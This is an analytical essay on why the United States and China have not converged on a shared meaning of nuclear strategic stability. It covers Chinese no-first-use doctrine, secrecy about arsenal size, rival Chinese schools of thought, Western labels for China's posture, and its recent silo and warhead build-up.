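# Chinese Conceptions of Strategic Stability and the Failure of US–China Nuclear Convergence

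## What strategic stability means and what convergence would require

Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, is a relationship between nuclear-armed states in which neither has a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to race to build more of them. By the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts understood the idea in much the same way, and their governments had made it part of their arms talks. The United States and China both use the term now, but they have never agreed on what it requires of their nuclear forces.

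In May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention American or Chinese nuclear weapons. In *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Davenport (2026) interpreted the phrase as being about politics and economics as much as the military balance. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* and concluded that the governments meant different things by the phrase.

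Six months later Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen, declared themselves committed to strategic stability, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither the English text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), nor the Chinese one, Xinhua's *中俄美元首和平宣言* (2026), defines the term, which appears in Chinese as 战略稳定 (zhanlüe wending). Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that the leaders also did not set out any steps toward limits on their arsenals.

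### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat's credibility depends on the weapons that would survive to carry it out. A first strike is a nuclear attack by the side that moves first, and in its most ambitious form it aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be launched. A second strike is the retaliation, and a state that could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. It can protect that capability by putting missiles on trucks and submarines or in hardened silos. Mutual vulnerability exists when each of two states could inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on the other, no matter which struck first.

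Crisis stability is the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis. Such an incentive can arise when a state doubts that its weapons would survive an attack. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the full statement of this problem to a 1960 book by the strategist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two states in a crisis each have missiles that the other could destroy, and neither wants war. The first state's leaders have a reason to fire early because they may lose their missiles if they wait. The second state's leaders can work this out, which gives them a reason to fire even earlier, and the first can work that out in turn. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He argued that it could turn an already severe crisis into nuclear war, but never that it was the main cause of nuclear war.

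The same fear can also prompt slower responses. Over days, a government can put its forces on alert, as China's defense minister Lin Biao did on October 18, 1969, when he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it can move existing weapons. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the year before. Over years, it can build more warheads and new kinds of missile, and a rival may see the build-up as aggression and build more weapons too. Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build more weapons in response to the other side's forces. Acton takes these examples as evidence that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales.

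Damage limitation, by contrast, means using strikes, tracking and missile defense to reduce the harm that an enemy's nuclear retaliation could do. An attacker would first hit as many weapons as possible on the ground, with nuclear or accurate conventional weapons, and missile defenses would then try to "mop up" the survivors in flight, as Acton puts it. This worries a state with a small arsenal more than one with a large arsenal. In a hypothetical case where an attack destroys nine in ten missiles and defenses stop three quarters of the rest, five missiles would get through from a force of 200, compared with 50 from a force of 2,000.

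A government that thinks nuclear war is possible has a reason to want the ability to reduce the number of warheads that would hit its cities. Its rival fears that this ability would weaken its own power to retaliate, and so has a reason to build more weapons or, in a crisis, to use them sooner. Acton adds that the fear can have this effect whether or not it is technically justified.

Whether two states are mutually vulnerable is a separate question from whether they accept that vulnerability. *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017) distinguishes the two in its account of a May 2017 workshop of American, Chinese and Japanese experts in Washington. It treats China's ability to retaliate against the United States as a scientific judgment with some uncertainty, and Washington's response as a strategic choice. The participants generally agreed that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese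 retaliation, but disagreed over whether Washington should recognize, and thereby accept, that vulnerability or try to limit it.

### The American meaning

American officials and analysts mostly use "strategic stability" to mean crisis stability combined with arms-race stability. According to Acton, this is the narrowest of three uses distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the talks on New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. A broader use means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest means a regional or global order in which states live in harmony. Acton found that, of the governments that regularly use the phrase, the United States uses it most consistently, usually in the narrowest sense. But the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US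 nuclear policy, used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them. The narrow definition is also the most common among nuclear weapons specialists, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*.

The narrow sense gives American planners a way of judging weapons. Linton Brooks, who has taken part in nuclear talks both in government and outside it, explains the reasoning in a paper that Schoff and Li include in their volume. If each side's forces can survive a first strike and do unacceptable damage in return, starting a nuclear war is irrational. Weapons that survive attack therefore help stability, and weapons that tempt an attacker harm it. A silo-based missile with several warheads is tempting, because an attacker who destroys the one missile removes them all. The 2010 review accordingly put a single warhead on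 each American land-based intercontinental missile, and justified the change as reducing the incentive to strike first. (Brooks's labels differ slightly from the usual ones. He reserves "crisis stability" for the absence of an incentive to use force of any kind first, and calls the nuclear part "first strike stability".)

Not all Americans accept this reasoning. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2021), a think tank, the common element of the Cold War approach was the expectation that mutual vulnerability would make deterrence reliable. Critics of that approach have long objected that governments go to war for political reasons, whatever the technical balance between their missiles. Acton agrees, but replies that in a severe political crisis it still matters whether either side feels pressed to fire first. Brooks would widen "strategic stability" to cover conventional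 war, since a nuclear war between the United States and China would almost certainly grow out of one. But he warns that there is no obvious point at which to stop widening the term, and that it can end up as a synonym for foreign and military policy in general. This problem already arises with China, where officials and scholars use the term in both a narrow and a broad sense. Li and Zhao (2016), in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, report that "deterrence" and "arms race" also have very different connotations for Chinese and American experts.

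### What would count as convergence

Convergence here means that the two governments come to share a working definition of stability that shapes their forces or their agreements. It would be observable in three steps.

1. Shared words: both governments use the same term in official texts.
2. Shared criteria: both apply the same test to a weapon, so that they could agree, for instance, on whether a new missile defense site makes a first strike more tempting.
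3. Limits or practices based on those criteria, such as a ceiling on warheads or a rule about how many a missile may carry.

The United States and the Soviet Union completed all three. In their June 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (American Presidency Project), they named strategic stability as an aim of their next negotiations and said that agreements would serve it by making weapons more survivable and removing incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also tied stability to actual reductions, on the pattern of the START treaty they were then negotiating (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). They did not need a common philosophy to do this. Brooks recalls that the Soviets accepted the American concepts late and that the two sides never fully understood each other's thinking.

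Some things resemble convergence but fall short of it. For decades, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). An American strategist might well call that stabilizing, since it makes a sudden Chinese attack harder, but China adopted the practice for its own reasons, not because it shared a test of stability with Washington. Two governments can also sign the same treaty for unrelated reasons, which is perhaps valuable but lacks the second step of convergence.

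Agreement among experts is weaker evidence still, and its weight depends on who takes part. Diplomats call official talks between governments track 1. In track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside scholars and retired officers. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. At the 2017 workshop, Chinese and American experts broadly agreed on what crisis stability and arms-race stability mean. This shows that the concepts can be understood in both languages, but not that either government uses them to plan its forces.

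The United States and China have held few official (track 1) talks on strategic stability. The 2010 review proposed a dialogue on the subject, but seven years later Brooks called the effort a failure. He concluded that years of trying had produced no meaningful official discussion, that Beijing appeared to regard the unofficial talks as an effective substitute, and that the two countries had no common definition of strategic stability. The two governments held an official meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China did not follow it up, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

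The 2026 declarations satisfy the first step, though there is some doubt about the May formula because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. The evidence below tests whether anything in the US–China record satisfies the second or third step. It covers the 1996 nuclear test ban, two decades of unofficial talks, and what the two governments have said and done since the summits.

### The arsenals and the main dates

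The United States and China have very unequal nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda made the following estimates for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as of January 2026.

| | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 620 |

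"Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The United States has about six usable warheads for every Chinese one, and Russia has about seven. The figure of 34 is the least certain in the table because it rests partly on what American officials have suggested in private. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the Chinese total at about 600 in July, but its two lead authors are the same, so it is hardly an independent check.

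China's arsenal is also growing. Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that it has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then it would be only about a quarter the size of the present American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Some analysts, including Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, already write of three nuclear "peers", although China is not yet one by warhead count. Perry World House doubts that the arms control of the superpower era can be adapted to three powers.

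| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | China tests its first nuclear weapon and pledges never to be the first to use one (no first use) | Kristensen and Korda |
| 1985 | President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declare that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought | Arms Control Today |
| June 1990 | Washington and Moscow agree on criteria for strategic stability | American Presidency Project |
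| 2010 | The United States proposes a dialogue on strategic stability with China | Schoff and Li |
| January 2022 | Five nuclear powers, including China, repeat the 1985 formula | Arms Control Today |
| November 2023 | US and Chinese officials meet on nuclear arms control | Arms Control Today |
| July 2024 | China breaks off nuclear risk talks over US arms sales to Taiwan | Davenport |
| February 5, 2026 | New START expires | Davenport |
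| May 14–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and adopt the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | White House |
| November 19, 2026 | China, Russia and the United States announce a dialogue on nuclear risks | Xinhua |

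## China's nuclear doctrine and its two meanings of stability

China exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and announced the test the same day in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). The statement already contained most of the doctrine that Chinese officials defend now. In it, Beijing said it had built the bomb because of American "nuclear blackmail" and aimed to break the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, and proposed a world summit where nuclear powers would, as a first step, promise not to use theirs. It also declared that China would never "at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. Later Chinese governments have repeated this no-first-use pledge almost word for word.

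Nuclear blackmail means forcing concessions from a country by threatening it with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders thought they had experienced it. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general, writes in Li and Zhao's collection of essays by Chinese specialists that Washington seriously considered nuclear strikes on China more than once, during the crises in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. According to the 1964 statement, the nuclear powers were "haughty" because their opponents had no bomb, and their threats would lose much of their effect once the opponents had one too. On this view, a Chinese bomb was useful mainly for countering other countries' nuclear threats.

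### Why a few weapons seemed enough

Mao Zedong called the atom bomb a paper tiger, but he also said it became a real tiger when others had it and China did not. Sun Xiangli, an arms control researcher at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, collects Mao's remarks on numbers of weapons in Li and Zhao. In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country such as West Germany. He reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once China had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb its cities.

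The reasoning is that deterrence does not grow in proportion to the number of weapons. A government that threatens China hopes to gain something, such as a concession over Taiwan, but losing even a few large cities would outweigh any such gain. The hundredth warhead therefore adds far less than the first few. The number of weapons a state needs also depends on its targets. A state that plans to destroy its enemy's missiles needs more weapons whenever the enemy builds more, while a state that plans only to retaliate against cities does not. Pan argues that the American and Soviet plans for nuclear war left both countries unable to decide how many weapons would be enough.

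Chinese leaders also saw no need for nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. Mao's generation had spent much of its life fighting stronger armies on Chinese soil, and expected to wear down any invader in a long "people's war". Cost also mattered. Premier Zhou Enlai warned against wasting money on excess weapons, and Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that China's nuclear weapons would be "merely symbolic" in the long run.

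But the force still had to be able to retaliate. Mao thought that too few weapons would not serve their purpose, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw weapons research, wanted "the minimum means of reprisal". In 1963 the leadership gave missiles priority over bombers, because Chinese aircraft had a short range and were easy to destroy. From the late 1970s the missile force dug storage and launch tunnels deep into mountains, a project known as the Underground Great Wall. In the 1980s Chinese scientists successfully tested a neutron bomb, a battlefield weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but the leadership chose not to deploy it because it was of no use in a strategy of retaliation.

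Officials now call the aim a "lean and effective" force. Sun explains that "lean" means having no more warheads than retaliation requires, and "effective" means that the weapons can survive an attack and do their job. The formula includes no number, and the number required depends on how many warheads an enemy could destroy or intercept, so a growing arsenal can still be "lean." Zhou allowed for growth from the start. In the late 1960s, he asked for enough nuclear material to make the first warheads and to keep reserves.

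### How secrecy protected a small arsenal

When China acquired long-range missiles in the 1980s, it had so few that it could not count on any surviving an attack. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li Bin, a physicist and arms control specialist, describes China's solution, which was not to disclose how many nuclear weapons it had. Chinese experts call this "quantitative ambiguity".

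For example, an attacker might have located 20 Chinese missiles and be confident of destroying all of them. If it knows that China has exactly 20, it can strike without fear of retaliation. If it does not know the total, it may have missed three more, which could destroy three of its cities. Its own count cannot rule this out, because it could find 20 missiles whether China had 20 or 23. The attacker will not strike if it decides that the possible gains are not worth the risk of losing three cities. China can therefore deter an attack even if it has only 20 missiles, as long as the attacker cannot be sure that there are no more.

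Publishing the total would remove this protection, since the attacker would know when it had found everything. A state with thousands of warheads can publish its total at little risk. Chinese scholars have made this point to Americans in unofficial talks, according to Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who writes on transparency in Li and Zhao. These scholars therefore think secrecy helps crisis stability.

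American and other Western experts usually draw the opposite conclusion. Wu reports that they argue armed forces change slowly while intentions can change quickly, so a count of weapons is more informative than a promise. Chinese scholars reply that intentions matter more, and point out that Washington does not worry about British warheads. This reply does not address how secrecy can harm arms-race stability even when it helps crisis stability. A rival that cannot count China's weapons may assume a high number and build its own forces to match.

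Quantitative ambiguity depends on a gap between the weapons an attacker has found and those that might exist, and better detection narrows the gap. If an attacker finds 20 missiles using poor satellites, there could easily be others, but there probably are not if it has searched the whole country with good ones. Li writes that as American detection improved, China could no longer rely on hiding how many missiles it had, so it developed road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles. An attacker might then know exactly how many missiles China had but not where they were, which Chinese experts call "geographical ambiguity".

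Li expected this change to make China more open, since a country that hides where its weapons are has less need to hide how many it has. But Beijing still publishes no total, and the United States is working to locate the hidden weapons. In his essay for Brookings, Li says that Washington has strengthened its tracking of Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to develop ways to follow mobile missiles from space.

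### The no-first-use pledge and American doubts

Read literally, the pledge forbids China from using nuclear weapons first, even if it is losing a conventional war, including one over Taiwan, or believes that a nuclear attack is coming. It does not limit how many weapons China has or how quickly it could fire them. China has also promised never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none, or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. The foreign ministry now dates this second promise to October 1964. In its statement that month, however, China only proposed that all nuclear powers make such a promise, and Pan writes that China made its own later. The date matters little, because the no-first-use pledge already rules out nuclear attacks on countries without nuclear weapons.

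For decades, China's forces were consistent with the pledge. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and might have waited days or weeks before retaliating, to establish who had attacked and on what scale, as Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar, wrote in a 2020 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These practices are better evidence than the pledge itself, because changing them takes time and a rival might notice.

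American strategists nonetheless tend to assume that China, like any nuclear power, would use its weapons to coerce others. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) reports that they expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it faced conventional defeat. Deterring Chinese first use is Washington's main nuclear objective toward China. Some Chinese statements have added to doubts about China's no-first-use policy. In July 2005, Major General Zhu Chenghu, a professor at China's National Defense University, said that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States aimed missiles and precision weapons at targets on Chinese territory. In April 2013, a defense white paper did not mention no first use, and the defense ministry had to explain that the policy had not changed.

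Xu Weidi, a senior colonel and researcher at the same university, discusses both episodes in Li and Zhao. He points out that the 2013 paper was not about nuclear policy and calls Zhu's remark a personal opinion. But he adds that the remark made China's determination over Taiwan more credible, which comes close to admitting that doubts about the pledge can be useful to Beijing.

The usual Chinese reply to the doubters is that China is too large and populous for a conventional war to destroy, so it would never need nuclear weapons as a last resort. This is a good answer for an invasion of the mainland, but a weaker one for the case that worries Americans, in which China is losing a war over Taiwan at sea and in the air. That case also worries the minority of Chinese scholars who want to abandon the pledge. Pan reports their argument that China, as the weaker conventional power, would have no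 choice but to threaten first use. Li's better reply is that nuclear powers have suffered setbacks in conventional wars before and did not dare to use nuclear weapons to reverse them. Pan adds that China's forces are not equipped for a contest of first use with the United States. Both are reasons why first use would be a bad decision for China, but neither guarantees how its leaders would act in a losing war.

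### Conventional strikes and launch on warning

A conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would strain its no-first-use pledge the most. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy Chinese launchers or command posts, but the pledge as written would bar China from responding with nuclear weapons, even as it lost the means to retaliate later.

In unofficial talks in the 2000s, American participants repeatedly asked what China would do if its nuclear forces were attacked with conventional weapons. Xu records that the Chinese always answered, "Want to know the answer? Try it, and you will know." Zhao explained in his Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that the Americans mainly wanted to find out whether China's no-first-use pledge was credible, but some of the Chinese heard a veiled threat. A clear answer would have hurt China either way, because ruling out nuclear retaliation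 would have told Washington that such an attack was safe, while saying it would retaliate would have made its unconditional pledge conditional.

Some Chinese scholars would accept conditions on the no-first-use pledge. Pan, writing in Li and Zhao, asks whether China needs a new definition of nuclear attack that covers strikes on its leadership, military command system or satellites. He quotes one scholar's list of exceptions to the pledge, which includes attacks on China's nuclear weapons or civilian nuclear plants, the destruction of the Three Gorges Dam, and the occupation of Chinese territory. With all these exceptions, the pledge would rule out rather little. Pan says that most researchers and decision-makers want to keep it as it is, and official policy has adopted none of the exceptions. Zhao's 2020 proposal would instead have the nuclear powers jointly promise not to attack one another's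 nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Zhao concedes that this would be hard to verify, but India and Pakistan have a similar agreement about nuclear facilities.

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after satellites and radars detect incoming missiles but before those missiles land. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, argued that China could do this under the right conditions, and that it would not violate China's no-first-use policy because the enemy would already have launched.

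The argument holds if the warning is correct, because the enemy has then used nuclear weapons first. But after a false alarm, China would use them first while believing it was retaliating. Zhao notes that Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide, perhaps too few to check that the alarm was genuine. He also thinks China would gain little from launching on warning, because its mobile missiles and submarines increasingly allow it to absorb an attack and retaliate afterward. Even so, China's 2015 defense white paper promised for the first time to improve strategic early warning, and China repeated the promise in 2019. Better early warning would make launch on warning possible, but it has other uses, such as giving China time to move weapons out of danger, so the promise does not prove that China has decided to adopt that policy.

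### The proposed treaty

China answers doubts about its no-first-use pledge by asking the other nuclear powers to make the same one. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Russia had dropped its own general commitment two months earlier, but in September 1994 it exchanged no-first-use promises with China alone. When President Bill Clinton visited in June 1998, China pressed him for a similar agreement. The Americans declined, and the two governments agreed only not to aim their nuclear weapons at each other.

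*No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the latest version. It proposes a treaty in which each of the five powers would commit never to use nuclear weapons first against another party. The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests. China would also accept a political statement instead of a treaty. The draft elements include no inspections or limits on weapons.

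This reverses the order followed by Washington and Moscow, which limited weapons by treaty while leaving first use open. China wants to restrict use before it discusses numbers, on the theory that states will give up weapons more easily once those weapons have a smaller role. Anyone who doubts China's unilateral pledge has little reason to trust the same pledge in an unverified treaty. The United States would also give up more than China, which has already renounced first use. It would lose an option that it keeps for extreme circumstances threatening its vital interests or those of its allies.

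### The white paper of November 2025

Beijing explains its doctrine mainly in white papers, official policy statements written partly for foreign readers. They change slowly. The nuclear passages of the 2019 defense paper largely repeated those of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019). In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on arms control since 2005. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes it as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but says it gives only a limited explanation of why China is building up its forces.

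In its white paper on arms control, the Chinese government reaffirms no first use and promises to keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". It describes a "lean and effective" force with better early warning, command and control, rapid response and ability to penetrate defenses. It does not say how many warheads it has, and maintains that openness about intentions and policies is the most useful in practice, with the no-first-use pledge as the best example. As Rust (2025) wrote in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, more detail was never likely.

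Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, contrasted China's promise to keep a minimum arsenal with American intelligence that it has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, so "minimum" clearly does not mean a fixed size. The government's promise never to join a nuclear arms race does not rule out growth either. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, explained that Chinese speakers use "arms race" to mean a contest for global dominance. China could therefore add missiles to restore a retaliatory capability that American defenses had weakened, and still say that it was not racing. Li wrote this before most of the recent growth, so the definition was not invented to excuse it. But outsiders cannot use the promise to predict how large the arsenal will become, which is what American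 planners most want to know.

### The holistic and reductionist schools

The white paper also shows that Chinese officials use the term "strategic stability" in more than one way. When they warn that missile defense and new technologies are upsetting the balance between offense and defense, their meaning is close to the narrow American one. Elsewhere they promise a "holistic view" of how arms control contributes to stability, and connect stability to a fair international order and to addressing the root causes of conflict.

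In his Brookings essay, Li traces these uses to two schools of Chinese experts. The holistic school, which he associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, regards stability as a property of the whole relationship between countries. It sees nuclear weapons as one factor among many and holds that talks limited to them cannot succeed. Li says this view is widely influential among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners.

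The reductionist school uses almost exactly the narrow American definition. Li places himself in this school, along with other technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin, a colonel at the National Defense University. Its members often work on nuclear strategy and take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners, but Li considers their academic influence narrower.

Even when relations are bad, a reductionist negotiator could discuss whether a particular missile makes a first strike more tempting. A negotiator with a holistic view would want to repair the relationship first. Wu, writing in Li and Zhao, finds the same holistic thinking in Chinese policy on transparency, and notes that progress on political trust can settle many technical disputes at once, but that technical work stops when the political problem is stuck. China's decision in July 2024 to break off nuclear talks because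 of US arms sales to Taiwan fits this pattern, although a government may also suspend talks simply to apply pressure.

The line between the schools is less sharp than Li's labels suggest. In her chapter in the same collection, Lu argues that even arms control specialists find it hard to understand US–China stability by looking only at nuclear issues. Her account includes trade, political trust and the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and she proposes an eventual end to American sales of advanced arms to Taiwan. She applies the narrow test too, for example when she objects to American missile defenses, but she does not think passing it would be enough.

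Li describes another Chinese idea of stability that the American definition omits. Many Chinese believe that falling behind in technology invites attack, a lesson they draw from the Opium War that began in 1839. For them, a technology can affect stability before anyone deploys it, because a country that has mastered it could deploy it later. This helps explain why China developed a neutron bomb that it did not intend to field. It also leads to misunderstanding, because Chinese experts worry that American military projects will lead to scientific breakthroughs, while American experts worry that Chinese projects will become deployed weapons.

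The Chinese experts whom Americans meet in unofficial talks are often those whose definition of stability is closest to the Americans' own, while the broader definition has more influence among the people who conduct China's foreign policy. Agreement in these talks may therefore make the two governments' views seem closer than they are.

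## How Western analysts classify China's nuclear posture

Official Chinese statements do not settle how many weapons China needs, what it would strike, or how quickly it could fire. Western analysts have looked for answers in Chinese military writings and in the weapons China has built, and most of them use one of three labels, which lead to different predictions. Minimum deterrence relies on a small force able to destroy a few cities in retaliation. Assured retaliation aims only for a force that is sure to survive a first strike and hit back, whatever its size. Limited deterrence adds options for fighting and controlling a nuclear war short of all-out retaliation.

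| | Minimum deterrence | Assured retaliation | Limited deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force size | Small and fairly steady | As large as survival requires, so it grows with the enemy's ability to destroy or intercept it | Larger and more varied, with regional weapons |
| Targets | A few cities | Mainly cities | Military forces as well as cities |
| Alert level | Low, with warheads in storage | Low if the weapons can hide, higher if they cannot | High enough to act during a war |
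| Use | Only after a nuclear attack, perhaps days later | Only after a nuclear attack | At several stages of a war, possibly first |

### The evidence for each label

In 1995 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used Chinese military writings to argue that Chinese strategists favored limited deterrence and had never really accepted minimum deterrence. James Johnson summarizes and builds on this argument in *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting* (2019). According to Johnston, the strategists had since the late 1980s described a force that would deter conventional as well as nuclear war and, if deterrence failed, would compel the enemy to back down. It would need missiles that could survive attack and penetrate defenses, shorter-range weapons for military targets, missile defenses and early-warning satellites. China lacked most of these in 1995, so the writings showed that some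 officers wanted such a force, but not that the leadership had agreed to pay for it.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, gave more weight to the forces China had built. In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), which takes its title from Marshal Nie's phrase, he argued that Chinese leaders thought even a small force on low alert would deter an attack. Stockpile estimates supported his argument. The Federation of American Scientists once put the stockpile at some 200 warheads, about half the previous estimate. American intelligence had repeatedly expected more. Kristensen and colleagues recall that the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020. China's decision not to deploy its neutron bomb suggests that its restraint was at least partly a choice, although a lack of money or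 skill could also help explain the small arsenal.

In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros described China's posture as assured retaliation. They wanted to explain why China had lived for more than three decades with a force that either superpower might have destroyed in a first strike. In their view, China's leaders believed a few weapons were enough, and domestic politics kept the military from developing its own nuclear doctrine. They thought China wanted a credible second strike with as few weapons as possible. Assured retaliation is close to minimum deterrence, but it requires that enough weapons survive a first strike, so the number of weapons can rise when survival becomes harder.

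Five years later, Fiona Cunningham and Fravel asked whether better American missile defenses and precision weapons would push China toward a first-use posture. They predicted that China would instead expand its arsenal modestly and leave some ambiguity about its no-first-use pledge to help deter conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. China has so far kept its declared policy, as they predicted, but its arsenal has grown more than they expected.

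### Uncertainty or warfighting

Wu Riqiang, the former missile designer, argued in 2013 that China had relied on an attacker's uncertainty rather than on assured retaliation. If an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, its chance of destroying all 20 would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The remaining 64 percent chance that at least one missile survives may well be enough to deter an attack, but it is too low for China's leaders to call their retaliation assured. With 100 missiles, the chance of losing them all would fall below 1 percent.

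Wu saw an advantage in aiming only to make an attacker doubt that it could escape retaliation, because leaders could then keep tight control of their nuclear weapons. To make retaliation certain, they might have to let commanders launch without orders from Beijing, in case an attack cut communications.

Zhang's history supports Wu on the United States. In 1965 China planned four types of missile, for targets ranging from American bases in Asia to Moscow and the continental United States. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, it redirected the program against Moscow. In the 1980s its leaders judged the force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, although it could barely retaliate against the United States, which was by then a partner against Moscow. Even in 2019, most of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

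In contrast to Lewis, Johnson argues that China had already shifted in practice toward a limited warfighting posture. By warfighting he means using nuclear weapons to deny the enemy victory, control escalation or force an acceptable end to a war, not to carry out a disarming first strike. His reasons are that China had acquired much of the technology that Johnston's strategists lacked, and that it was combining its nuclear forces with conventional missile forces built for preemption. He quotes Zhao Xijun, a former deputy commander of China's missile force, who called the "flexible application" of deterrence across both kinds of weapon indispensable.

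Johnson acknowledges that only a few Chinese strategists openly favored warfighting and that no official document had endorsed it. His case therefore depends heavily on hardware, but an accurate mobile missile is also useful for retaliation. Some of the hardware has also turned out to be less formidable than the reports he cited had suggested. One analyst had estimated that the DF-41, a new intercontinental missile, could carry as many as ten warheads, and other reports described nuclear cruise missiles for Chinese bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-41 can carry up to three warheads and conclude that China has no nuclear cruise missiles in its active stockpile.

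### The size and pace of the build-up

In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. Lewis, the main proponent of the minimum deterrence label, was one of the researchers. The fields have 320 silos: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China is also building 30 silos in its mountains for older liquid-fuel missiles. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and amount to about three-quarters of the American intercontinental force.

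The same researchers estimate the parts of the Chinese force as follows.

| | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 475 | over 400 |
| DF-26 regional missiles | about 300 | about 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 tubes on six submarines | at least 72, if every tube has a missile |
| Bombers | about 20 | up to 20 |

Many of the intercontinental launchers may be empty. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that more than 100 of the desert silos held missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and saw no widespread loading, though they accept that it could have happened unobserved. They saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in spring 2024 and think China was repairing faulty lids. American intelligence had blamed the faulty lids on corruption in the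 Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

This uncertainty affects the warhead count. The Pentagon said the stockpile stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620, but they get above 600 only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, their count could be as low as about 460. Their figure is therefore not a fully independent check on the Pentagon's.

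The starting point is also disputed. If China had 290 warheads in 2019, as Zhang writes, the arsenal has slightly more than doubled. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, which would mean it has nearly tripled. At the time, the Pentagon expected doubling to take a decade, but it later estimated that China had passed 400 warheads by 2022. American forecasters, who had overestimated the arsenal's growth in the 1980s and 1990s, underestimated it this time.

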